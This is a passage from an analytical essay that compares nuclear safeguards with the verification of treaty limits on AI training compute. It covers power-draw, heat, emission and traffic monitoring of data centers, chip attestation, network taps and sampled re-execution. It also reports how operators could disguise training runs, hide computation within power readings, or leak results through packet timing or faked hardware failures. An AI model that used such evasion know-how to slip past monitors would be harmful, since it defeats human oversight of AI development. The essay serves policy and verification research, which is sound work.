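The nearest equivalent of conversion time for AI is the time an operator would need to exceed a limit on training. Conversion times depend on the form of the material, and the agency uses the same estimates for every state. The time for a training run, however, depends on how many chips the operator has. The following table assumes H100s at 40% utilization and that training speed rises in proportion to the number of chips, which is optimistic for very large clusters.

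| Chips | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 2.9 days |

A 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run on 100,000 chips would take about a month, so a monthly check might not come until the run was ending. With a million chips, an operator could complete ten such runs between two checks. Detection deadlines for data centers would therefore have to shrink as clusters grow, and only continuous monitoring would be fast enough for the largest ones.

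When plutonium disappears from a store, the state still has days or weeks of work ahead of it, which gives the agency time to act. But an operator that exceeds a training limit has already done most of the work, so inspectors would have to recognize the run before it reaches the limit to give any warning.

### A stable quantity and a drifting one

The amount of plutonium a bomb needs depends on physics and the designer's skill. In 1977, an advisory group of safeguards experts proposed numbers for the agency's detection goals as provisional guidelines for planning inspections. Cochran argues that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too large. He cites estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that a one-kiloton weapon needs 3 kg of plutonium with low technical capability and 1 kg with high capability.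 He also points out that the agency's values are inconsistent, because one significant quantity of uranium at just under 20% enrichment, about 375 kg, would yield almost 80 kg of weapon-grade uranium, or three significant quantities.

The agency has kept its values of 8 and 25 kg. Whether they are right is disputed, but if inspectors adopted Cochran's lower values, they wouldn't have to reduce them again every year.

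A limit on training computation has no comparable physical basis. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that a state either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, while the strategic value of AI rises gradually with performance. No amount of computation corresponds to the amount of material needed for a first bomb. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, and they chose their ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP as a precaution.

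The capability that a given amount of computation buys also keeps rising. Researchers find better model designs, training methods and data, and later models match earlier ones with less computation. Estimates of how fast this happens vary widely:

- Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Their 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 14 months.
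- Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which means a halving every six months.
- Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found much slower progress for small models. From experiments and published results, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain out of an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. They trace most of the rest to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage grows with the scale of training.

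If the last finding is right, a low limit becomes outdated more slowly than a high one.

Suppose an agreement fixes its limit at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and never changes it. After *t* months, with a halving time of *h* months, the best model that the limit permits is as capable as one that would have needed

10<sup>26</sup> × 2<sup>t/h</sup> FLOP

at the start. The table gives the result after two years, along with the limit that would have kept the permitted capability constant.

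| Halving time | Gain per year | What 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is worth after two years | Limit needed to hold capability constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8× | 3.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 3.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 8 months | 2.8× | 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 6 months | 4× | 1.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 5 months | 5.3× | 2.8 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

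At the slow rate, the fixed limit would allow about three times what the negotiators intended, and at the fast rate about 28 times. The calculation assumes that progress continues at past rates, but it could speed up or stall.

This also makes compute accounting harder. In the earlier example of a data center with 100,000 chips, inspectors using a balance with a 2% error could reliably detect a gap of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP over 90 days. A limit that starts at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and falls in proportion to efficiency gains would drop below that level after about 33 months at the slow rate and about 12 months at the fast one. Inspectors would need increasingly accurate measurements to keep enforcing the same rule.

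The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would slow this drift by restricting the research that causes it. Nuclear safeguards don't need similar restrictions, because new ideas in physics don't reduce the amount of plutonium in a store or make it harder to weigh.

### Gains without a large training run

A training limit also misses some of the ways developers improve AI systems, such as using more computation at inference. A reasoning model writes out long intermediate steps before it answers, and an operator can have a model try a problem many times and pick the best result. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that extra inference computation can add new capabilities without a new training run, but doesn't estimate how large the gain is.

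The operator has to repeat the extra computation at inference for every question, so a cap on the number of chips would limit how widely anyone could use it, but a rule that counts only training would not. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let existing models keep running, so it would leave this route to better performance largely open, although its research restrictions might slow the discovery of new techniques.

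Another way is to start from a model that already exists. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made its reasoning model R1 by training its earlier model V3 further. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and later adds a run of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Each run is below a limit of 10<sup>26</sup>, but together they total 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>. An agreement could count all the computation in a model's history, but inspectors would then need reliable records of every model it came from. Developers can also download and modify openly released models, or train a new model on the answers of a stronger one, which makes the new model's history harder to define.

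Low-enriched uranium gives a state a similar head start, reducing the enrichment work left from 5,400 to 900 separative work units. The IAEA therefore sorts material into categories, with shorter detection deadlines for material that is closer to a weapon. An agreement on AI could sort models in the same way and require closer supervision of further training of the strongest ones. But enriching reactor fuel uses it up and leaves a gap in the accounts, while further training of a model need not, because the developer can train a copy and keep the original.

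### After a late detection

If inspectors discover a theft of uranium too late to prevent it, the uranium is still a physical object in one or a few places. The state could give it up, or others could find and secure it. Mixing it with natural uranium makes it useless for weapons until someone enriches it again. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted about 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, which became fuel for American power plants. This shows that dilution works, but it is little evidence that stolen material can be recovered, because Russia acted willingly.

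Iran shows how hard recovery could be. Its stockpile of uranium at up to 60% enrichment was about 441 kg by the agency's figures, enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Mixing it with some 7.5 tonnes of natural uranium would bring it down to 4%, but someone would have to find it first. In February 2026 the agency could give no information about the stockpile's size, composition or whereabouts, according to Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). It also didn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had told it about shortly before the attacks, as Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026) reported. Even so, the amount of missing material has an upper limit, because hiding uranium doesn't create more of it.

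Model weights have no such limit. A one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Inspectors can watch an operator delete a copy, but this doesn't prove that no other copy exists. Daley writes that detecting a banned run after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning." Stopping a run halfway doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the operator could resume it elsewhere from a saved copy.

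Late detection would still have some value, because running a model takes chips. A state that lost access to its large data centers could not serve a big model to millions of users or run thousands of copies of it. But a single copy needs far fewer chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold a one-terabyte model, which is fewer than the 16 H100s that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility.

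Daley concludes that monitoring has to work during training. He suggests continuous attestation, in which chips produce cryptographically signed reports of what they are doing, together with a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity. He also suggests that the parties agree on graduated consequences in advance, so that a response doesn't have to wait for negotiations.

### Revising the limit

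Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that limits can be changed. Scher and colleagues would allow changes to theirs and keep the governing council small so that it could decide quickly. A schedule for lowering the limit would help considerably. Suppose the parties assume that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, and lower a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP accordingly. If the true halving time is five months, after two years the limit will permit about 3.5 times the intended capability, compared with 28 times if it had been left unchanged. If the true halving time is 14 months, the limit will be too strict by a factor of about 2.4 after two years.

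The parties would have to agree on the rate, however, and some of the evidence would be secret. A company that finds a much better training method has good reason to keep it secret, and its government might encourage this. Every reduction would also bring smaller developers under the rules. A lower limit would not affect models that developers had already trained lawfully under the old one, and they could keep improving those models.

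Under Daley's own proposal, the United States and China, for example, would declare every training run above a certain size and let each other monitor it, but they could train models as large as they liked. He considers training computation a defensible indicator for the near term because a large run needs many chips, much electricity and a good deal of coordination, and can produce evidence before the model is finished. Even if the threshold were somewhat out of date, each government could still learn about the other's largest projects, whereas an outdated cap would permit training it was meant to prevent.

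The warning would miss efficient projects below the threshold, and it would help only if the other government had time to respond. Daley also assumes that neither side expects a small lead to become permanent. A government that did would have little reason to announce its largest training run in advance.

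## What radiation reveals and what a working data center reveals

To stop a banned training run before it ends, an inspector would need sensors that show what the chips are doing in real time. Researchers have proposed measuring a data center's electricity use, heat, electromagnetic emissions and network traffic. Nuclear material is easier to identify with sensors, because uranium and plutonium constantly emit radiation in a pattern specific to each isotope.

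### Measuring uranium and plutonium

When a uranium or plutonium nucleus decays, it often emits gamma rays at energies characteristic of the isotope. The gamma rays that uranium-235 emits most often have an energy of about 186 kiloelectronvolts. A detector counts gamma rays at each energy, and a peak at 186 kiloelectronvolts points to uranium-235.

The size of the peak can also show the enrichment. Uranium absorbs its own gamma rays so well that a detector held against a full container registers only those from a thin outer layer. The count depends on the share of uranium-235 in that layer and hardly at all on how much uranium lies behind it. If a reference container at 3% enrichment gives 600 counts per second and a similar one gives 800, the second is at about 4%. An early article in the IAEA Bulletin describes inspectors measuring enrichment with sodium iodide detectors, which are efficient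 but can't separate gamma rays of similar energy. Plutonium isotopes emit many gamma rays of similar energy, so inspectors need the finer resolution of a germanium detector to tell them apart.

Enrichment plants can use a version of this method with no inspector present. An instrument on a pipe counts the gamma rays from uranium-235 in the gas and calculates the total amount of uranium from the gas's pressure and temperature. The ratio of the two gives the enrichment.

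Gamma rays are less suitable for finding the mass of a large piece of plutonium, again because the piece absorbs most of them. Neutrons escape more easily. Some plutonium nuclei, mainly plutonium-240, split spontaneously and release about two neutrons at once, while most other neutrons arrive singly. A neutron coincidence counter surrounds the container with detectors and counts the neutrons that arrive almost together. This gives the mass of plutonium-240, but plutonium-239, the main isotope in weapons, hardly ever splits by itself. To get the total mass, inspectors therefore also need the isotopic ratios, as *Neutron coincidence counting* points out, and they can obtain these from the gamma rays:

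plutonium mass = plutonium-240 mass ÷ share of plutonium-240

A counter reading of 60 g of plutonium-240 would mean the container holds 1 kg of plutonium if the material is weapon-grade, which is about 6% plutonium-240, but only 250 g if it came from a power reactor, where the share is perhaps 24%. The full calculation also corrects for other isotopes and for fissions that the neutrons cause.

The inspector then compares the result with the operator's declaration. These measurements have a relative uncertainty of 1 to 10%, according to Nuclear Engineering International. If the operator declared 1 kg, measurement error would be unlikely to explain a reading of 700 g but might explain one of 970 g. To find smaller discrepancies, inspectors take samples for chemical analysis.

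These methods work well without an inspector because the signal comes from the material. The operator doesn't have to supply any data and can't switch the signal off, since plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years. Neutrons and many gamma rays also pass through the wall of a closed container. With suitable calibration, the instruments can identify the material inside and measure how much there is.

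Uranium is harder to detect than plutonium. A 25 kg piece of weapon-grade uranium metal emits a few dozen neutrons per second, whereas 8 kg of weapon-grade plutonium emits around half a million. To measure uranium with neutrons, inspectors use a counter with its own neutron source, which makes some of the uranium-235 split. Shielding can weaken both gamma rays and neutrons, so a low reading doesn't prove that a container is empty. In spent fuel, the fission products radiate so strongly that they mask the plutonium's radiation, and inspectors have to rely on other evidence of how much plutonium the fuel contains.

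### Electricity and the amount of computation

Electrical power is the data-center signal most directly linked to computation, because every operation uses energy. An inspector could clamp a sensor around a supply cable without opening the servers or trusting their software. The reading would at least show that a large machine was running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that training BLOOM, an openly released language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That averages 150 kilowatts, about what a few hundred data-center GPUs draw. Ansari considers power monitoring ready for such coarse detection, but a power reading alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

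Compute accounting would require converting energy into a number of operations. The conversion depends on the type of chip, and many data centers contain several generations. If the chips in a building draw 10 megawatts at full load, they could be 25,000 A100s with a combined peak of 7.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second, or about 14,000 H100s, the next generation, with a combined peak of 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup>. An inspector with a reliable list of the chips could correct for this difference.

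Even a single chip has no fixed energy cost per operation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, describe the power of a machine as

P = r × F + P<sub>0</sub>

Here F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation, and P<sub>0</sub> is the power that goes to everything else, such as cooling. The meter shows only P, while the operator influences F, r, and P<sub>0</sub>. The energy per operation depends on the format of the numbers, their values, where the chip stores them, and the chip's voltage.

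Suppose an honest operator could need from 80 to 120 megawatt-hours for a declared job. The inspector would have to accept a reading of 120. If the job used 80, the other 40 could have powered undeclared work.

Kimpson and colleagues measured these ranges on A100s and calculated how much computation could be hidden without contradicting a power reading, as a share of the machine's maximum speed in the declared number format. In the worst case it was 116%, which exceeds 100% because hidden work might use a faster number format. This figure combines extremes that may not occur together, but a schedule designed to match the expected energy still hid at least 41%. The most that could be hidden fell to 5.9% under the most restrictive conditions they considered, which included letting the verifier re-run the declared work.

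For the earlier example of 100,000 chips over 90 days, 5.9% of full capacity would be about 4.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, more than twice the estimated training compute of GPT-4. The A100 results may not carry over exactly to other chips. But the calculation assumes a perfect meter, so better metering wouldn't reduce the gap.

### Electricity and the kind of work

A chip's power draw can also show what kind of work it is doing. Each training step ends by updating the model's weights, which inference does not do. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that this update was especially easy to recognize because it produces a short, deep dip in power.

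In one study, researchers clamped a probe around the supply cables of an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, and trained a classifier on the recordings. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used the chip's built-in readings of power, temperature, memory use and other quantities. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) also used a probe on an H200, but gave the detector only examples of permitted work. All three studies tested detection when the operator tried to disguise training.

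| Study | Hardware | Sample | Main result | Detection of disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine Nvidia GPU models, built-in sensors | 1,404 runs, about 117 GPU-hours | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% for the hardest disguises |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200, external probe | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings of 5 seconds | 97% accuracy | At least 99% for three disguises, 48–88% for a fourth |
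| Kimpson | One H200, external probe | 62 runs, 23.4 hours | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9% of 5-second windows for each of five disguises |

Rahman and Tajdari used built-in readings that pass through software the operator controls, so an inspector could rely on them only if the hardware prevented tampering. Their study is more useful for judging whether a classifier trained on one chip works on another. A classifier trained on one model of data-center GPU was more than 90% accurate on other data-center models, but classifiers trained on consumer GPUs often fell below 50% on data-center ones. Inspectors would therefore need training examples from hardware similar to what they monitor.

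An external probe avoids the problem of false readings, and the disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested reduced training speed by 28 to 69%. The fourth disguise used low-rank adaptation, which adjusts a finished model by training a small addition to it. Detection rose to at least 98% after the researchers added a rule that looks for the dip in power. They designed this rule knowing what the disguise was, so the result is little evidence of how well the rule would detect new disguises. Because low-rank adaptation restricts what the model can learn, it is probably a bigger problem for limits on modifying existing models than for limits on training large new ones.

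Kimpson's detector learns what the declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else, so Kimpson doesn't have to anticipate disguises. It caught all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. An alarm means only that the chip is doing something the operator hasn't declared, and ordinary non-AI work triggered alarms almost constantly. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to investigate but doesn't by itself establish a violation.

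This approach depends on honest recordings of every kind of permitted work. When the recordings left out idle time, the detector signaled an alarm 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. If the recordings include training, the detector can learn to classify training as permitted, with no warning sign. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and regularly test the detector with known training. They would have to repeat this for each new kind of work, which could take a lot of effort at a data center that serves many models.

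False alarms could be an even bigger obstacle. At one false alarm every 8.8 hours per chip, 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. The true rate could be very different, since this estimate rests on a single alarm and the test included only about half an hour of the chip generating text. An inspector could look for alarms on many chips at once, but none of the three studies tested this on a large cluster.

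### A meter for the whole building

Inspectors could measure the power supply of a whole data center instead of fitting a probe to every chip. Large training runs could be visible there because the chips calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power, repeating this cycle about once a second. Thousands of chips do this together, so the building's power use rises and falls with them.

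Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that follows this rhythm even when its speed changes. In simulations where no one tried to hide the training, it found at least 96% of training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needed at least two power readings per second, far more than a typical billing meter reports.

The most effective of the eight simulated disguises hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows. But by combining the 288 windows in a day, the detector still caught 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per day. In an experiment with a small language model, the disguise also increased the computation needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267%, depending on the version. It is uncertain whether the increase would be as great for a large model.

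Other activity can produce a similar rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues mention large batches of inference, the chips' own power management, and small training runs that an agreement might permit. Equipment that smooths the power supply could hide the rhythm altogether. Data-center and grid operators already have reasons to smooth swings in power, so inspectors couldn't treat such equipment as evidence of cheating.

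No one appears to have published a test of this kind of monitoring at a real, full-scale data center, with or without an operator trying to evade it. Kimpson and colleagues based their simulated training on published measurements, but had no measurements to check their model of inference against. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that identifying a state's workloads from power use would probably be difficult, though more feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the state's code. The 2026 results are encouraging for single chips, but only a few researchers devised the disguises, and a state could put far more effort into disguising its workloads.

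### Heat and electromagnetic emissions

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. An inspector could estimate the amount from the flow of coolant and how much it warms up:

heat removed per second = coolant flow × specific heat × temperature rise

Water flowing at 24 kg per second and warming by 10 °C carries away about one megawatt of heat. Measuring this heat reveals no more about the number of operations than a power meter does, but it could help check the meter. If the cooling system removes 12 megawatts and the meter shows 10, some electricity may be bypassing the meter. Weather and stored cold water complicate the comparison, and the coolant smooths out the one-second rhythm of training.

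The changing currents in a chip also produce electromagnetic emissions, which an antenna can pick up. In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) proposed monitoring these emissions in military systems, such as drones, after inspectors had checked the software. A change in the emissions could mean that someone had altered the code. Mittelsteadt said the idea needed further research.

*Kraken* (2026) describes how an attacker could use emissions to extract details of a model from a distance, so monitoring them could expose an operator's secrets. Emissions from a data center are also much harder to interpret than those from one GPU, because thousands of chips and their power supplies emit signals at the same time. Kimpson and colleagues left heat, sound and electromagnetic emissions to later work in their study of hidden computation. There also seems to be no published test of heat or electromagnetic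 sensors in a full data center against an operator trying to mislead them.

### The volume of network traffic

Chips that train a model together must regularly combine the weight changes each has calculated. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per value, one set of changes takes up two terabytes. Sending it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 27 minutes, so communication alone would take about five years in a run with 100,000 steps. By comparison, a group of chips that writes 100,000 words per second sends only about 5 megabits of text per second.

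Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference to prevent large training runs. Operators would divide their chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and only a slow one to the outside. The groups could still answer users' questions but couldn't train a large model together efficiently. Inspectors would need physical access to check the cables, but wouldn't need to see any code. A group of 128 H100s could still train a model alone, but at 40% utilization it would take about seven months to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and more than 60 years to reach 10<sup>26</sup>.

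The method would work less well if an operator had legitimate reasons to send large amounts of data, such as generating video or loading new models. Researchers are also developing training methods that exchange less data. As these improved, an inspector would have to lower the permitted bandwidth, and the lower limit might eventually interfere with ordinary inference.

Traffic can also be combined with other signals. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), O'Gara and colleagues suggest recognizing large training runs by the number of chips, their steady high utilization and the pattern of communication between them. Ansari reports that classifiers using power, network bandwidth and activity inside the chips identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but the operators in that case weren't trying to hide anything. There also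 appears to be no published test of a limit on traffic volume against an operator who is trying to hide something. Inspectors would learn more by reading the traffic itself, but that would require the operator to reveal more.

### Idle chips and stored plutonium

A data center's power, heat, emissions and traffic all depend on what the chips are doing, and none of them identifies a regulated substance. Kimpson tested a detector on a run in which the chip did all the calculations of training but discarded every update, so it produced no trained model. The detector flagged this run just as it flagged real training. A gamma spectrum, by contrast, can identify plutonium whatever its owner plans to do with it.

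The difference is greatest when the material and the chips are not in use. Plutonium on a shelf keeps emitting neutrons, so a suitable detector can confirm for decades that the material is still there. An idle chip draws a little power and produces almost no network traffic, and a chip that is switched off gives no signal. If the power reading for a row of servers drops to zero, an inspector can't tell from the meter whether the operator has switched off the chips or taken them away.

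## Telling permitted from prohibited work on the same chips

Some rules on AI would depend on which model a data center runs, what data went into the model and what people use it for. These can differ without any difference in the building or the chips. Nuclear plants are dual-use too, but a state that misuses one usually has to change something physical, and inspectors look for that change.

### Dual use in a plant and on a chip

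The closest nuclear parallel to a data center is the enrichment plant, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or weapon-grade uranium. To make weapon-grade uranium, the operator has to reconnect the pipes between groups of centrifuges or feed the product through them again. Inspectors can detect the more highly enriched uranium that either method produces. An operator who wants weapon-grade plutonium from a power reactor has to remove the fuel after months instead of years, before too much plutonium-240 builds up, and then take it to a reprocessing plant. Cameras at the spent-fuel pond would record the fuel arriving early and leaving.

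A data center operator can switch from serving users to training a model by starting a different program. The chips and cables stay where they are, and the work still consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes computing power as much more dual-use than fissile material.

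Some violations could use the same program as permitted work. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses an agreement with a list of approved models and a list of forbidden uses, such as covert influence campaigns. According to the draft, the hardest violation to catch would be an operator secretly running an approved model for a forbidden use. The agreement would allow the chips, software and model weights, and only the text going in and out would break the rules.

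### Who drew the civil-military line

Civil and military nuclear technology are less clearly separate than critics of the nuclear analogy sometimes suggest when they contrast them with AI. Historians such as Itty Abraham and Gabrielle Hecht have questioned such neat categories, which governments negotiated and kept arguing about. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promised states without nuclear weapons a share in the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. In 1974 India set off a device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The IAEA's standard agreement also lets a state withdraw material from safeguards to fuel a submarine, which is a military use but not an explosive one. The agency classes uranium as "highly enriched" from 20% enrichment, although its properties don't change abruptly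 at that level.

So the line is partly political. But once governments agree on a number, inspectors can measure whether a container of uranium is above or below it. Detectors couldn't settle the argument over India's test because the dispute was about the test's purpose.

An agreement on AI could set a threshold as exact as the 20% threshold for uranium enrichment, such as 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. But an inspector can't reliably tell from the chips or the finished model whether a developer exceeded it. Rules about forbidden uses would be even harder to check because they concern purpose, as the dispute with India did.

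### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues split the task into checking the work an operator declares and checking that the operator has declared all its work. They draw on the literature and 18 expert interviews to outline six layers of verification for work that uses thousands of AI chips over several months.

| Layer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Most detailed view of the work | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and older chips may need replacing |
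| Network taps outside the chips | Could work with existing chips | Strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips |
| Power meters and similar sensors, with re-execution | Could work with existing chips | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs a separate trusted cluster |
| Whistleblower programs | Fairly simple, with precedents | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
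| Interviews with staff | Fairly simple, with precedents | Staff may lie without inspectors noticing |
| National intelligence | A state may be able to act alone | Adversarial, and hard for third parties to check |

Baker and colleagues think each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully developed, and they call the layers largely independent. An interview and a power meter are largely independent, but taps and sensors could both depend on re-running work on a trusted cluster, so a trick that defeated the re-run might defeat both layers. Baker and colleagues also expect that states could get around all three technical layers until research advances substantially. The three layers that rely on people would need less preparation.

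Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by whether they monitor, verify or enforce, and rates each on a four-point scale from deployable now to speculative. Cloud companies' billing records, which are deployable now, show how many chips a customer used and for how long, but they don't cover companies that own their chips. Ansari rates identity checks on cloud customers as near-term, and counting operations on the chip as needing research. The mechanisms a treaty would need most, including on-chip counting and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, are the least mature. Ansari based these ratings on published work rather than new tests, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

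The following technical methods would either examine the work itself or restrict what the chips can do together.

| Method | Input | Check | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed chip logs | The chip's record of its software, model and operations | The signature is valid and the log agrees with the declaration | A signed list of work |
| Network taps | A copy of the data on the cables | Stored data match fingerprints taken at the time | Reliable records for later tests |
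| Re-execution | Sampled inputs, code and model weights | A trusted cluster gets the same result | Match or mismatch |
| Bandwidth limits | Cables and network equipment | Connections between groups of chips are slow | Assurance that large training runs would take too long |

### Logs that the chip signs

Through a process called attestation, a chip can provide evidence of its own work if the manufacturer has built a secret key into it. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software carries an approved signature. It then computes a hash of the software it loads and signs the hash with its key. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the software changes. An inspector can check the signature without knowing the secret key. Nvidia's H100 and its newer Blackwell chips already offer attestation as part of confidential computing, a feature that protects a customer's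 data from the cloud company running the chips.

To verify workloads, a chip would also have to log which model and data it used and how many operations it did. The H100 already counts operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and they are accessible through the chip's firmware. Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined operator.

Ansari also describes two designs that would need new hardware. One would spread small security blocks across the chip, each counting down an allowance of permitted use. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up at most 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. The other design would put a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor everything that enters and leaves the chip. It would be easier to protect physically, but it would be a single point of failure, and its effect on speed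 is unknown. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough data centers to have them.

Even if the hardware worked, the parties might not trust it. A cloud customer can choose to trust Nvidia, but a Chinese inspector in an American data center may not, and an American inspector would have the same doubts about Huawei chips. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of methods for verifying chip designs and manufacturing, which found that no single method gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. For example, a factory could hide a change in the silicon that no software update can remove. IAEA inspectors can bring their own detector and test it on a reference sample, but inspectors using attestation have to rely on measurements made by the chip they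 are inspecting.

An accurate log can also be hard to interpret. If a hash matches a declared program, the inspector knows which program ran but still has to find out what it does. An operator could write the program so that training is hard to recognize, and Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem.

### Recording the traffic

Network taps copy a chip's traffic from the cable, so they don't rely on the chip to report its own work. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a simple device with fixed functions that copies the data passing through a cable and computes hashes of it. The inspector receives only the hashes, while the operator stores the data. Later the inspector picks a period at random, and the operator must bring that period's data into an isolated computing facility. If the hashes match, the operator hasn't altered the data. Software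 in the facility then re-runs the work and reports a result in a format both sides agreed on in advance.

This resembles the electronic mailbox at fuel fabrication plants, where operators submit their figures before they know which day inspectors will check. The draft's target is a system that would add less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, to the cost of the monitored hardware, and that installers could add to existing data centers within weeks or months.

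What taps can record depends on where they are placed. Taps between chips would record the intermediate numbers that chips exchange when they share a job, but would miss work that stays within one chip. Baker and colleagues consider it an open problem to show from this traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job.

Cankaya and colleagues instead place their device at the boundary between the data center and the outside world. It is meant to stop the operator from secretly sending out the results of a hidden job, though it wouldn't prevent the job itself. An operator could hide messages in the technical labels on data packets or in the timing between packets. The device therefore overwrites the labels with random values, which both sides help generate, and releases packets on a fixed schedule.

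The operator could still send messages out, for example by faking hardware failures and encoding information in the moment at which each response breaks off. For a data center with 200,000 GPUs, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would carry about one kilobit a day if the number of failures stayed normal. That is far too little for a set of model weights but enough for a short answer, and the useful result of a secret AI job might be only a sentence long. A thief at a nuclear plant would have to get kilograms of plutonium past the radiation detectors at the exits.

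Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested the device in hardware. Their software simulation processed about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have built equipment that filters traffic at that rate, so speed is probably not the biggest obstacle. The design also assumes that data can leave the building only through the tapped cables, and guaranteeing this is a separate problem.

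### Re-running a sample

For re-execution, the inspector needs the inputs, code and model weights of a piece of declared work, and a cluster to run it on. IAEA inspectors don't have to measure every container in a store, and inspectors wouldn't have to re-run every job. If a share *p* of the records is false and the inspector checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

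1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

Cankaya (2026) calculates in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that if one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. This holds for any total number of records much larger than the sample.

Checking inference would take little extra compute. Cankaya assumes a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token (a word or part of a word) and requests that average 6,000 tokens. Re-running 3,200 of these requests would take about 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. On the same assumption, all the requests that pass through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many AI models, take about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP a day, so the checks would add about one part in 100,000 to that total.

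Sampling can find violations that are too small for compute accounting to detect. In the earlier example of 100,000 chips over 90 days, a secret training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be about 0.3% of the total computation, far too little for a balance with a 2% error to detect. But if the operator covered the run with false records of equal size, 3,200 random checks would miss every false record only about once in 30,000 attempts.

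However, the operator could do all its declared work honestly and run the secret job on chips that it reports as idle. Every re-run would then match. Sampling only shows whether the declared work is genuine, so inspectors would still need a power meter or some other check on the undeclared time. A probe on a chip's power cable, like the one Kimpson tested, could show that a chip reported as idle is busy.

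A mismatch may also have an innocent cause, such as a flipped bit in memory or an error in the checking software. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* warns that an operator who can blame a malfunction has less reason to fear detection, and that an agreement would collapse if inspectors treated every fault as cheating. The draft therefore calls for extensive testing to learn what false alarms look like, and for an agreed investigation procedure that ends by identifying either an error or a violation.

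### Computation that does not repeat exactly

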